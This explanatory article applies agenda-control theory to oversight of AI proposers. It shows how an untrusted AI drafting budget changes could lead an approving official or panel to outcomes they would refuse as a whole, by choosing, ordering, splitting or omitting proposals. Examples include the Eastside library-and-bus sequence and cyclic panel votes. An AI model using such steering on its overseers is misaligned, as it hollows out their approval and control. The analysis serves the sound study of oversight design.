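# How an untrusted proposer can steer a trusted gatekeeper through the choice and order of proposals

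## What are a proposer and a gatekeeper, and what does it mean to steer one?

In many institutions, one party can only make proposals and another can only approve or refuse them. School boards send budgets to voters, legislative committees send bills to the floor, and some AI agents ask their users for permission before they act. Political scientists use the term "agenda control" for the power to decide what comes up for approval and when. Nothing happens without the approving party's consent, and research on agenda control examines how much this protects that party.

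Suppose a city lets an AI system draft changes to its budget. A finance official reads each change and either approves it, which puts it into the budget, or refuses it, which leaves the budget as it was. The AI cannot change the budget on its own, and the official does not write proposals.

Several cities have moved partway towards this. Olympia, Washington, hired the vendor Tyler Technologies to collect data on its programs. The vendor then used AI to draft a 300-page report with ways to save between $19.4 million and $28.4 million, according to Government Technology's *AI Found $28M in Possible Cuts to Olympia, Wash., Budget*. Staff checked the whole report for errors, and the city manager said state law ruled out some suggestions. The Star's *ChatGPT helps prepare this mayor's talking points* (2025) reported that a chatbot helped draft San José's $5.6 billion budget. Jacksonville, Florida,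 is testing AI on the budgets of three departments. The head of a technology think tank told Jacksonville Today, in *Jacksonville tests artificial intelligence in city budget process* (2025), that the AI does research and makes recommendations there, and people complete the budget. National finance ministries are more cautious. The OECD's *AI in public financial management* found that they favour automation and forecasting over "prescriptive" AI, which suggests courses of action.

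City staff in these places can still rewrite, merge or discard what the software produces. The official in the simple case can only say yes or no, which makes it easier to see the effect of the power to propose alone. The difference matters for advice like that in Florida League of Cities' *City Spotlight Budgeting* (2026), which recommends AI as decision support and would leave budget priorities to elected officials and finance staff. If the software also selects the proposals they see, the right to refuse them is not enough to keep officials and staff in control of priorities.

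### The parts of the arrangement

The *proposer* chooses what to put forward and when, but cannot put anything into effect alone. The *gatekeeper* approves or refuses each proposal, and may be one official, a committee with a voting rule or a piece of software. Some papers use "gatekeeper" for the proposer instead. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) describes an agenda setter "who acts as a gatekeeper for proposals", meaning the person who decides which bills reach a vote.

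The *default* is what stays in force if the gatekeeper refuses a proposal. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, a study of budget referendums, called it the status quo or fall-back position, and gave zero spending and last year's spending as examples. They noted that the law generally fixes the fall-back, so the proposer cannot choose it. In a series of votes, this is true only of the original default, because each approved proposal becomes the default for the next vote. In the model by Ali and colleagues, the proposer may put one alternative against the current default in each round, and the winner becomes the default for the next round. Only the policy that survives the last round takes effect. A budget office may instead carry out each change on the day it is approved, and some changes, such as the sale of a building, are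 hard to reverse.

The *acceptance set* contains the proposals that the gatekeeper would approve against a given default. Suppose an official thinks $44 million is the right sum for the city's libraries, and minds an excess as much as a shortfall of the same size. If the libraries now get $40 million, the official approves any figure from $40 million to $48 million (counting a tie as a yes, as Romer and Rosenthal do). If they now get $43 million, the official approves only figures from $43 million to $45 million. If a refusal would cut their budget to $30 million, the official would approve anything from $30 million to $58 million. Romer and Rosenthal proved that a voter who would approve a proposal against one default would also approve it against a worse one. The acceptance set therefore depends on both the gatekeeper and the default, and it changes whenever an approval changes the default.

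The *agenda* is the set of proposals together with their order. A proposer may have to announce it in advance, or may be free to pick each proposal after seeing what happened to the last one.

### What "trusted" and "untrusted" mean

A trusted party is one that is not working against the people it serves, but it isn't necessarily capable. A trusted official may be tired, hurried or out of their depth, and the conditions of the job may make real scrutiny impossible. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) drew on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to describe how people supervise AI agents. They argue that oversight becomes nominal when people have too little visibility or control. An approval prompt then gives the appearance of supervision, while the person approving lacks the means to judge what the agent has done. That person can still be loyal, and therefore trusted,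 whereas a gatekeeper who takes bribes is not. The bribes explain what such a gatekeeper approves, without any theory of agendas.

An untrusted proposer is one that might be working against the people it serves. It may be honest in every proposal it makes, but the designers of the arrangement do not rely on that. They want to know the worst it could achieve with the powers it has.

A proposer doesn't have to be plotting to pose a threat. In Romer and Rosenthal's referendums, the proposer is typically someone like a school superintendent, who "may quite sincerely believe" that more spending on schools serves the community. Their argument requires only that the proposer wants a larger budget than the voters do and picks proposals accordingly. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, similarly adapt the economic theory of delegation to AI systems.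 That theory assumes an agent with interests of its own. They assume instead that a system may have inherited or developed dispositions that diverge from its instructions, without anyone, including the developer, having intended it.

### Steering the gatekeeper below its starting point

Write $x_0$ for the original default, $x_1$ for the state of the budget after the first approval, and so on up to the final state $x_T$. Refusals change nothing and drop out of the sequence. Let $A(x)$ be the acceptance set against the default $x$, and let $x \succ y$ mean that the gatekeeper prefers $x$ to $y$. The central question is when the following can happen:

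$$x_t \in A(x_{t-1}) \ \text{ for every } t = 1, \dots, T, \quad \text{and yet} \quad x_0 \succ x_T .$$

In harmful steering, the gatekeeper approves every step but ends with something it likes less than what it started with.

One kind of gatekeeper is immune to harmful steering. Suppose an official has a fixed ranking of all possible budgets, knows what each proposal would do, and approves a change only if the resulting budget ranks at least as high as the current one. Then each budget in the sequence ranks at least as high as the one before it, so $x_T$ cannot rank below $x_0$, however many proposals the AI makes. Harmful steering therefore requires at least one of these conditions to fail.

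Even a small lapse by the official can be enough for the AI to steer the outcome. Suppose the AI proposes closing the library's Eastside branch. The official approves because a bus takes Eastside's readers to the central library in fifteen minutes. Two months later the AI proposes cutting that bus route, which loses money. The file gives ridership and costs but doesn't mention libraries, since a bus proposal normally wouldn't, and the official approves again. Eastside has now lost both its library and the bus to the central one. The official would have refused a single proposal to cut both, but neither proposal looked wrong on the page. At the second approval, the official judged the bus route by itself instead of considering the whole budget with the branch already gone.

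A committee can reach the same result without any such lapse. If its majority preferences form a cycle, a majority may prefer each step to the one before it, while a majority also prefers the starting point to the end.

There are two versions of the test: comparing $x_T$ with $x_0$ by the gatekeeper's own preferences, and checking whether the gatekeeper would have refused $x_T$ as a single proposal against $x_0$. They give the same answer if the gatekeeper never misjudges a proposal, but real officials do. If an official would also have approved the complete Eastside plan as a single proposal, the problem is the official's judgement, which no change to the agenda would fix. In the strict sense, steering by choice and order occurs only when the same gatekeeper would refuse the whole but accepts the pieces.

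Whether steering occurs depends on more than the list of proposals. In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (1990) named five things that must be specified to predict the outcome of such a process: what the proposer wants, what the voters want, the rules of procedure, how the voters reason, and who knows what. The main division in how they reason is between a short-sighted gatekeeper, who judges each proposal as if it were the last, and a farsighted one, who judges it by what it will lead to. A farsighted official might have kept the Eastside branch open, suspecting that the bus would be next.

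AI agents make the question more pressing because they take so many steps. Baum and colleagues use the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. Approving each item would defeat the purpose of having the agent. Checking the totals periodically is too coarse, and some harms show only afterward, when many small actions are considered together.

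### Steering within what the gatekeeper accepts

In the milder kind of steering, the gatekeeper ends no worse off than at $x_0$, but far from what it would have chosen. In the library budget example, the official wants $44 million, a refusal leaves $40 million, and the AI favours large library budgets. The AI proposes $48 million. The official considers that exactly as good as the default and approves it. The approval was correct and the official's ranking never changed, but the city spends $4 million more than the official thought right. Romer and Rosenthal's setter model, in which one proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, is a theory of how far a proposer can move the outcome in this way.

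"Mild" describes the comparison with $x_0$, not the size of the effect, which can be large when the default is bad. Romer and Rosenthal imagine a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge and needs a majority in a community of three voters. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a replacement the department can get approved. If the old bridge is bad enough, the budget that passes is larger than any of the three voters would like. Two of them still vote for it because the only alternative on the ballot is the old bridge.

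The two kinds of steering have to be detected in different ways. An official can catch harmful steering by comparing this year's budget with a saved copy of last year's and asking which is better. The same comparison shows nothing wrong with the $48 million library budget. To notice the loss, the official has to think of $44 million, a figure that no proposal contained. For the same reason, a record of past approvals is a weak defence against a proposer who makes a single well-chosen offer, though it may be a good one against a proposer who works in pieces.

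### The proposer's levers

A proposer can steer a gatekeeper in four ways without making a false statement. It can choose which option to propose, as when the AI offers $48 million for libraries rather than $44 million. It can choose the order of proposals. If the bus route had come first, the file on the Eastside closure would have needed an explanation of how readers would reach the central library. It can split one plan into several proposals or bundle several matters into one. Ali and colleagues show that a setter may gain by attaching a narrow question to others, even ones already settled in the setter's favour. It can also leave things out. Olympia's assistant city manager said that the AI-generated report never recommends raising money through a tax increase. Government Technology reported no sign that anyone meant to steer the city this way, but a council that worked only from the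 report would look for savings, fees and grants without having decided against taxes.

### Where the question comes from

The formal study of these levers began in the 1970s with committees and referendums. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a large flying club's choice of which aircraft to own. The researchers were members who had preferences about the fleet and could shape the agenda of the one meeting that would decide the matter by majority vote. They concluded that control of the agenda alone appears to be enough to control a group's decision, within limits they could not yet specify. Romer and Rosenthal had school budgets in mind, which by one 1975 count went to a referendum in twenty-two American states. Their sequel, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), examines what an agenda setter can do with a sequence of elections.

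Writers on AI came to the same division of powers while looking for a safe way to use very capable systems. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote about "Tool AI". A later blog post, Steve's *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, connected the term with oracles, systems that answer questions and take no other action. *Advanced nonagent*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, objects that if an oracle selects plans for their effects, putting out a plan is itself an action, and getting people to carry it out is part of the problem the oracle solves. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the gatekeeper's role to an AI as well, a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and can serve as a guardrail against an agent's dangerous actions. Language models have since played both roles in experiments. In *Vetoes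 and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), one copy of a model makes the final offer and others vote on it, with a known fallback if the vote fails.

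## How much can a proposer gain from one consistent gatekeeper?

Even a gatekeeper that is immune to harmful steering can end up far from the outcome it wants. The setter model shows how far when the proposer knows exactly what the gatekeeper will accept.

### The setter model in one dimension

Suppose the only question is how many millions of dollars the city spends on parks each year. The official who acts as gatekeeper has an ideal figure, $v$, and likes a budget less the further it is from $v$. The default, $q$, is below $v$, and the proposer's ideal, $p$, is above it. The proposer knows all three numbers and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, $x$.

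The official approves $x$ if it is no further from $v$ than the default is:

$$|x - v| \le v - q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q \le x \le 2v - q .$$

The upper limit, $2v - q$, is the mirror image of the default on the other side of the official's ideal. If $p$ lies below that limit, the proposer simply asks for $p$. Otherwise it asks for the limit. The outcome is therefore

$$x^* = \min(p,\; 2v - q).$$

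With $v = 10$ and $p = 30$, three different defaults give these results:

| Default | Official approves | Outcome | Distance of default from 10 | Distance of outcome from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 to 12 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 to 16 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 to 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

In every row, the official is exactly as well off as after a refusal, and the proposer gets the whole gain from the change. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies the same bargain from the gatekeeper's side. A gatekeeper does worst when the proposer knows its ideal policy exactly, because the proposer then offers a policy that is no better for the gatekeeper than the default.

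The official gains only if it prefers the proposer's ideal to the default. A proposer who wanted 15 would offer 15 against a default of 0, and the official would much prefer that to no parks budget. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) calls the policies that both sides prefer to the default the congruence region, and those that only the proposer prefers the conflict region. In the last row of the table, the congruence region runs from 0 to 20 and the conflict region from 20 to 60. The proposer's ideal of 30 is in the conflict region, so the proposer settles for 20, the border between the two regions. If the default is above the official's ideal, for instance at 12, the official would approve only cuts, so the proposer leaves the budget alone.

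Romer and Rosenthal compare their result with the standard theory of the time, in which two candidates compete for office and both offer what the median voter (the voter with half the electorate on either side) wants. That theory predicts a budget of 10 whatever the default is. In the setter model, only the setter can put 10 on the ballot, so voters gain nothing by rejecting a proposal in the hope of getting 10.

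The exact formula holds only if the official dislikes an excess as much as a shortfall of the same size. Romer and Rosenthal assume only that each voter has one ideal budget and likes others less as they move away from it in either direction. The proposer's limit is then the budget above the ideal that the voter considers just as good as the default.

### Why a worse default helps the proposer

A worse default enlarges the set of proposals the gatekeeper will accept. In the parks example, each million cut from the default therefore adds a million to the final budget, until the budget reaches the proposer's ideal.

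Giving the official more power to refuse can therefore lead to a budget the official likes less. Suppose the parks department may spend 8 without asking and needs approval only for more. It proposes 12, and the official agrees. If the city instead requires approval for every dollar, the department can propose 20, and the official will still agree because refusal would leave no parks budget. Romer and Rosenthal called a result of this kind "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". They applied it to zero-base budgeting, which Congress was then considering and which would have required agencies to justify their programs from nothing every five years. For a program that no majority wants to abolish, a default of zero may strengthen the agency that asks for the money.

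The default also determines whose opinion counts when the gatekeeper is a group of voters. In Romer and Rosenthal's bridge example, the voter who sets the limit on spending changes several times as the old bridge gets better, and isn't always the one whose ideal is in the middle. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for a new bridge wouldn't depend on the old one's condition, provided the new bridge is worth building at all.

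### Why a second round gains the proposer nothing

Suppose now that the proposer may come back after an approval, with the approved budget as the new default. Write $x \succeq y$ if the gatekeeper considers $x$ at least as good as $y$. Its approvals form the chain

$$x_T \succeq x_{T-1} \succeq \dots \succeq x_1 \succeq x_0,$$

and if the ranking is transitive, $x_T \succeq x_0$. This is the protection against harmful steering in symbols.

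The same relation means that $x_T$ belongs to $A(x_0)$, so the gatekeeper would have approved it at the outset. The proposer therefore can't do better over many rounds than with its best single offer. The argument doesn't require a single dimension, so it also holds for a city budget with hundreds of lines.

Working in small steps can leave the proposer worse off against this gatekeeper. From a default of 0, it can get 20 million approved at once. If it starts with 12 million instead, the official readily approves, but from then on accepts only figures between 8 and 12 million. The proposer ends up with 8 million less because the official now compares new proposals with 12 million rather than with no parks budget.

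A farsighted gatekeeper has the same protection for a different reason. It may approve a step that looks bad if it expects something better to follow. But it can always keep $x_0$ by refusing every proposal, so as long as it predicts correctly, it never chooses a path that ends lower than $x_0$.

### What the guarantee assumes

Rosenthal wrote that the setter model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The guarantee against ending below the default relies on fewer assumptions than the formula for the outcome does, but it still requires all of the following.

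- The gatekeeper can compare any two outcomes. Suppose an official cannot decide whether a clinic would be better or worse than the park now on the site, and approves anything that isn't clearly worse. The official may swap the park for the clinic, and later the clinic for a smaller park.
- The ranking contains no cycles. This is a mild demand on one careful person and a severe one on a committee.
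- The ranking stays the same from the first proposal to the last, and so does the gatekeeper, unless a successor ranks outcomes identically.
- The gatekeeper sees the full effect of each proposal, given everything it has already approved. Lupia (1992) argues that voters in referendums typically know more about the status quo than about a new alternative.
- The gatekeeper knows what refusal would lead to. Banks (1990), in *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, studied a setter model in which only the proposer knows this. The offer itself may then tell voters something about the default.
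- The gatekeeper makes no mistakes. If it sometimes approves a bad proposal by accident, a proposer can gain by asking repeatedly.
- The gatekeeper is trusted and applies its ranking honestly.
- Refusal leaves things as they were. The proposer cannot damage the default between rounds, and nothing else changes it.

Both halves of the result can fail if the gatekeeper changes. In *Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2017), each approved policy becomes the next default, and an election between rounds may replace the gatekeeper, the proposer or both. If the parks budget has a default of 4 and the official's ideal is 10, the proposer could get 16 today. But if it expects next year's official to have an ideal of 14, it does better to wait. The new official would approve 24 if the default were still 4, but no increase if it were already 16. The first official would consider 24 far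 worse than 4, even though neither official made an error.

Buisseret and Bernhardt call this "stepping back to leap forward." In one of their examples, Britain's Labour government tried in 1969 to limit the powers of the House of Lords. Left-wing members of the party, led by Michael Foot, helped defeat the plan because they wanted to abolish the chamber and feared that partial reform would make it last longer.

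The formula for the proposer's gain also holds only if proposals vary along a single dimension, the gatekeeper has a single ideal point on it, no rival can make a counter-offer, and the proposer knows what the gatekeeper wants.

### What if the proposer has to guess?

A proposer who doesn't know the gatekeeper's ideal faces a trade-off. A modest offer will pass but may gain the proposer less than it could have got, and an ambitious one may fail. If the proposer can try again after a refusal, it also learns something about the gatekeeper's ideal each time it is refused. A farsighted gatekeeper will anticipate this and may refuse an offer that it likes in the hope of a better one.

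Economists had reason to expect this to hurt the proposer. In 1972 Ronald Coase argued that a monopolist who sells a durable good cannot keep its price above cost, because patient buyers wait for the price to fall. Evdokimov (2022), in *The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining*, explains how the argument would carry over to policy. The gatekeeper compares today's offer with the offer it expects tomorrow rather than with the default, so the proposer competes with its own future concessions.

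In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023) showed that a proposer can sometimes escape this trap by making its low offer first, a tactic they call leapfrogging. In their model, the proposer keeps making offers until the gatekeeper approves one. Both sides prefer to agree sooner but are patient.

Their simplest case has a default of 0, a proposer whose ideal is 1, and a gatekeeper of one of two types. Let the low type have an ideal of 0.4 and the high type an ideal of 0.6. Each side measures its gain by how much closer the policy is to its ideal than the default was:

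| Policy | Gain to low type | Gain to high type | Gain to proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

The proposer's safe choice is a single offer of 0.8, which both types approve. It would rather get 1 from the high type, which prefers 1 to the default. But if the proposer offers 1 first and is refused, it will conclude that it probably faces the low type and offer 0.8 next. The high type expects this and prefers 0.8 to 1, so it also refuses the first offer. A patient proposer therefore gets no more than 0.8 by starting high and conceding.

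Leapfrogging reverses the order. The proposer offers 0.2, or very slightly less. The low type approves because it expects every later offer to be 1, and it prefers the default to 1. The high type refuses because 1 in the next round is as good for it as 0.2 now. After a refusal, the proposer is certain that it faces the high type and offers 1. The proposer has no reason to offer less later, since only the high type is left and it would approve 1, so the high type gains nothing by waiting.

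If the gatekeeper is the high type with probability $\mu$, leapfrogging gives the proposer an average of $0.2(1-\mu) + \mu = 0.2 + 0.8\mu$, which is more than the 0.8 from the safe offer when $\mu$ exceeds 0.75. At $\mu = 0.9$ the proposer gets 0.92 on average, compared with 0.9 from a single take-it-or-leave-it demand for 1. When the high type is very likely, the proposer is too tempted to ask for 1 straight away to stick to leapfrogging. For this case, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner construct an equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing) in which the proposer asks for 1 first and leapfrogs only later and only some of the time. The proposer's average gain is about the same.

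Leapfrogging redistributes the gains but preserves the guarantee, because both types still end up above the default. Each type gets 0.2, whereas the safe offer would have given the low type nothing and the high type 0.4.

The tactic also depends on the proposer being unable to make another proposal after an approval. If it could, as in the parks example, it would infer from an approval of 0.2 that it faced the low type. It would then propose 0.6, the most that type would accept against the new default of 0.2. But the high type wants exactly 0.6, so it would approve 0.2 as well, and the proposer could no longer infer the gatekeeper's type from the approval.

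### When repeated offers weaken the proposer

Ali, Kartik and Kleiner extend the result to a gatekeeper whose ideal may lie anywhere in a range. Under certain conditions on that range and the two sides' preferences, a patient proposer can do almost as well as if it could commit in advance to a sequence of offers. The same model also has equilibria that resemble Coase's prediction. In these, the proposer starts high and concedes quickly, and the gatekeeper gets roughly what it wants unless its ideal is extreme.

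Being able to ask again can leave a proposer worse off. Suppose the gatekeeper's ideal lies between 0 and 1 with probability density $0.5 + v$, so that higher ideals are somewhat more likely. A single take-it-or-leave-it offer of 1 passes if the ideal is at least 0.5, which has probability 0.625, so the proposer's average gain is 0.625. If the proposer can make offers indefinitely and both sides expect it to concede, it ends up near the gatekeeper's ideal, which averages 0.583. In a leapfrogging equilibrium, its average gain is again about 0.625.

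The rules and preferences don't determine which of these equilibria occurs. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner attribute the choice to norms, meaning what each side expects of the other. They note that norms have no such role when the proposer knows the gatekeeper's preferences, since earlier work showed that the outcome is then unique. A gatekeeper therefore benefits from a reputation for waiting only while its ideal is secret.

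With only two rounds, the proposer is safer. *Sequential referenda with sophisticated voters* (Rosenthal and Zame, 2022) extends the setter model to two periods with uncertain voter preferences, and compares naive voters with sophisticated ones who anticipate the second proposal. The setter never does worse with two opportunities than with one. If delay has no downside, the setter can match the one-round result by first proposing something nobody would approve and then making its best single offer. The second offer is also an ultimatum, because no third one can follow.

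Foresight doesn't reliably protect the voters in this model. It removes the setter's benefit from a second try for some distributions of preferences, but for others the setter exploits the voters' foresight and does better than it would against naive voters. Voters may also gain from the second try, since both they and the setter want to move away from a bad default.

Evdokimov identified a case in which the proposer profits from a second try without leapfrogging. The gatekeeper's possible ideals must be far apart. Suppose the low type's ideal is 0.2 and the high type's is 0.6. After a refusal, the proposer will offer 0.4, the most that the low type accepts. The high type considers 0.8 just as good as 0.4, so it approves a first offer slightly below 0.8. The expected concession works as a threat because the high type finds it too low. This cannot happen in ordinary haggling over a price,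 since no buyer thinks a price is too low.

### Evidence from Oregon school budgets

Oregon offered an unusually good test of the setter model. A school district could raise a certain amount each year without voter approval. State law tied that amount to a 1916 base and let it grow by 6 percent a year. Raising more required a referendum, and if it failed, the district could raise only the statutory amount. This default therefore varied widely between districts for reasons that had little to do with what voters wanted in the 1970s. In many districts it was too low to run the schools.

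Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed 111 Oregon districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. Proposals averaged $957 per student. They estimated that schools could not operate on less than about $211 per student, and that districts with a default just under this threshold proposed 14.3 percent more than districts just over it, an estimate nearly three times its standard error. In some districts, failed votes did close the schools for several months.

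Other results fit the simple model badly. A proposer who knew the voters' preferences would ask for the most that half of them would accept, and would always win narrowly. Only 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget at the first attempt, while 25 needed two votes, 13 needed three and 4 needed four. Above the threshold, proposals also rose slightly with the default, whereas the formula $2v - q$ predicts that they fall. Romer and Rosenthal's version with random turnout allows either direction, which makes its prediction hard to refute.

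Voters also misjudged the default, behaving almost as if state aid, which averaged $229 per student, did not exist. Counting that aid would have put nearly every district above the closure threshold. Part of the school boards' power over voters therefore came from a threat of closure that was weaker than it looked, and a model that assumes well-informed voters omits that part.

Ladha and colleagues used the repeat votes to look for strategic behaviour over several rounds and found hardly any. Of the 42 districts that lost their first vote, 16 proposed the same budget again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their proposal by more than 2 percent. The average proposal fell from $985 to $973. They found no clear sign that boards planned a series of declining offers or learned from the size of their defeat. With so few repeat votes, they could have missed a modest effect.

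An unchanged proposal can still pass later if different people vote. Ladha and colleagues describe a Michigan district where voters rejected a school budget and then approved the identical one. More women with school-age children voted the second time. The gatekeeper in a referendum is the people who vote, so it may change between rounds even when the electorate stays the same.

A change in Oregon's law provides further evidence. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least its previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation, if a vote failed. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited the boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default. A comparison over time avoids some of the doubts about comparing different districts, though other things may also have changed in those years.

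Proposers seem to gain more in large districts. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* examined Oregon districts that held referendums between 1981 and 1986. The large ones used low defaults and the implied threat of closure to get more spending than voters wanted. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found a similar pattern among 544 New York districts in 1975–76, where large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers and small ones made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted. Superintendents in small districts may have less room to ask for too much, or they may want the same spending as their neighbours.

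In more recent New York votes, from 2015 to 2019, voters rejected only 0.7 to 2.4 percent of first school budget proposals each year, according to Evdokimov. The state holds about 750 school budget votes a year. Voters rejected revised budgets more often, between 16.7 and 33.3 percent of the time. The setter model predicts high approval when a well-informed proposer takes everything it can. But approval would also be high if boards asked only for what voters wanted, so the approval rate alone can't show which is happening.

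### Evidence from the laboratory

The main finding from experiments, where researchers can set the default and the payoffs, is that a monopoly on proposals is valuable, but less so than the setter model implies. In *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, Eavey and Miller (1983) tested the claim that a bureau controlling the agenda can impose its favourite among all the options that beat the status quo. Their agenda monopolists could bargain with the voters but could not impose that outcome.

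Diermeier and Gailmard (2006), in *Self-Interest, Inequality, and Entitlement in Majoritarian Decision-Making*, studied how voters respond to unattractive offers. One player proposed how to divide a fixed sum among three people, and the division took effect if a majority accepted it. Otherwise, each player received a default payment that everyone knew in advance. The experimenters varied the proposer's default payment. A purely self-interested voter would ignore that amount and consider only whether the offer beat their own default. But the players reacted to the default payments as if these showed what each person was entitled to. Self-interest, a preference for equal shares, and a dislike of inequality all failed to explain the results.

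Both results come from people who bargained over stakes that the experimenters had created. When players divide money, each dollar one player gains is a dollar another loses, so an offer can look greedy in a way that a parks budget may not. Another committee experiment, *Veto power in committees* (2010), found that a proposer becomes much more powerful if it also holds a veto. The setter model already gives the proposer something close to a veto, since nothing can pass unless the proposer puts it forward.

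A gatekeeper who refuses offers that are barely better than the default breaks the approval rule the formula assumes, and may end up better off. Suppose the parks official has a default of 0, an ideal of 10, and a firm reputation for refusing anything above 14. A proposer who believes this will ask for 14 instead of 20. If the proposer doesn't believe it and asks for 20, the official must give in or leave the city without a parks budget.

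## When can the order of proposals lead a group of checkers anywhere?

Although a single official with a consistent ranking never ends up below the default, a panel of such officials can, even if every member knows exactly what each proposal would do. Different members make up the majority at each vote, so the panel's choices can form a cycle even though no member's own ranking contains one.

### How three careful officials can approve a budget they all dislike

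Suppose a panel of three officials takes over from the single official. The AI can put forward four versions of the budget, w, x, y and z, and a version passes if at least two officials prefer it to the current one. The city now has z. Ali and colleagues use an example with these rankings:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Official 2 | x | y | z | w |
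| Official 3 | y | z | w | x |
| Proposer | w | x | y | z |

The proposer wants budget w most. If it proposes w straight away, all three officials refuse, because each of them prefers the current budget, z. So it first proposes y, which officials 2 and 3 prefer to z. It then proposes x, which officials 1 and 2 prefer to y. Finally it proposes w, which officials 1 and 3 prefer to x. After three approvals the city has budget w, although all three officials still prefer z.

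Each official won two of the votes and lost one, and for each the loss outweighed the two gains. Nobody voted against their own ranking. This is harmful steering in the strict sense, since the panel would have refused w as a single proposal. A majority cycle makes this possible, in which y beats z, x beats y, w beats x, and z beats w.

### McKelvey's theorem

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that cycles like this are the normal case once policies vary along two or more dimensions. Each budget can be drawn as a point on a map, with spending on parks along one axis and spending on roads along the other. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers budgets closer to it. If every budget loses a majority vote to some other budget, a chain of majority votes leads from any point on the map to any other. A proposer who faces short-sighted voters can then lead them from any default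 to any outcome.

*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the theorem to much more general preferences. The extended theorem requires only that voters' preferences be continuous, so that a tiny change in policy never causes a jump in how much a voter likes it, and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The chains can even end at policies that every voter likes less than some available alternative.

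An unbeaten budget is unlikely to exist. A median line is a line across the map with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side, and a budget is unbeaten only if every median line passes through its point. If three officials' ideal budgets form a triangle, each side of the triangle is a median line, and the three sides have no point in common. No budget is therefore unbeaten, and McKelvey's chains can lead the panel from any budget to any other.

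*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) points out that the theorem's assumptions strongly favor the proposer. The theorem assumes that the proposer knows every voter's preferences, can make any number of proposals, and can make each one as different from the last as it likes. It also assumes that voters approve any improvement, however slight, and that they are short-sighted. Later work examined the assumption of short-sightedness most closely.

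### Foresight against an announced agenda

The plan to propose y, then x, then w no longer works if the proposer has to announce all its proposals in advance and the officials know one another's rankings. The officials can then reason backwards from the last vote. If x passes in the second vote, w will beat it in the third. If x fails, y will survive, because officials 2 and 3 prefer y to w. The vote on x is therefore a choice between w and y, so official 2 votes against x despite liking it best, and the panel ends with y.

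Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that when voters are farsighted and the agenda is fixed in advance, the best policy the proposer can get is its favourite among those the default does not cover. A policy $a$ *covers* a policy $b$ if a majority prefers $a$ to $b$, and every policy that a majority prefers to $a$ is also one that a majority prefers to $b$.

In the example, only y beats the default z. Since y and z both beat w, z covers w, and the proposer cannot get w. But z doesn't cover x, because y doesn't beat x. The proposer can get x by announcing x first and y second. If x passes, it will beat y in the second vote. If the panel refuses x, y will beat z. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between x and y, and officials 1 and 2 choose x. Official 1 would rather keep z, but z would lose to y in the second vote.

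An equivalent test is whether a chain of at most two majority votes leads from the default to the outcome. Going from z to y to x takes two votes, and reaching w would take a third. For farsighted officials to approve w, a refusal would have to lead to x, the only outcome that a majority likes less than w. But x cannot beat z, which a refusal would leave in place.

According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, this limit rests on earlier work that assumed every vote pairs one new proposal with the survivor of the last vote. Actual agendas in Congress often take other forms. If the proposer may use any form that common parliamentary practice allows, its influence grows again, even against strategic voters.

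### Why foresight fails against a proposer who adapts

Ali and colleagues removed the announcement. Their proposer picks each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote, as an AI system that drafts budget changes one at a time would. It can adapt, but it can't promise to make or withhold any later proposal. It wasn't clear in advance which difference would matter more.

In the four-budget example the officials lose everything that foresight had gained them. The table shows where the panel ends up, depending on the current default and the number of proposals still to come:

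| Current default | One proposal left | Two left | Three left |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

With one proposal left, the officials compare it with the default. The proposer offers its favourite among the budgets that would pass, which is y if the default is z, x if the default is y, and w if the default is x.

In the round before the last, the default is z. If the panel refuses the proposal in this round, it will get y in the last round. The proposer offers y. If the panel approves, y becomes the default and the last round leads to x. Officials 1 and 2 prefer x to y, so they approve.

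With three proposals left, refusing y leads to x, as the two-round case shows, and approving y leads to w. Officials 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they approve y. For the same reason, they next approve x and then w.

The proposals are the same ones that worked on the short-sighted panel, but the votes are different. Official 1 approves y, which they like least of the four, because they expect it to lead to w. Official 2 prefers y to z but votes against y because they also expect it to lead to w.

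All three officials would do better if they all refused every proposal. They can't rely on one another to do so, because in the last round the proposer would offer y and officials 2 and 3 would accept it. Everyone can foresee this, so joint refusal fails in the earlier rounds too. Unlike a single gatekeeper, no member of this panel can keep the default by refusing alone. Ali and colleagues leave open how far voters could protect themselves by forming a bloc. Here a bloc of official 1 and one other member would be enough, but the other member would have to keep a promise to refuse y in the last round despite preferring it to z.

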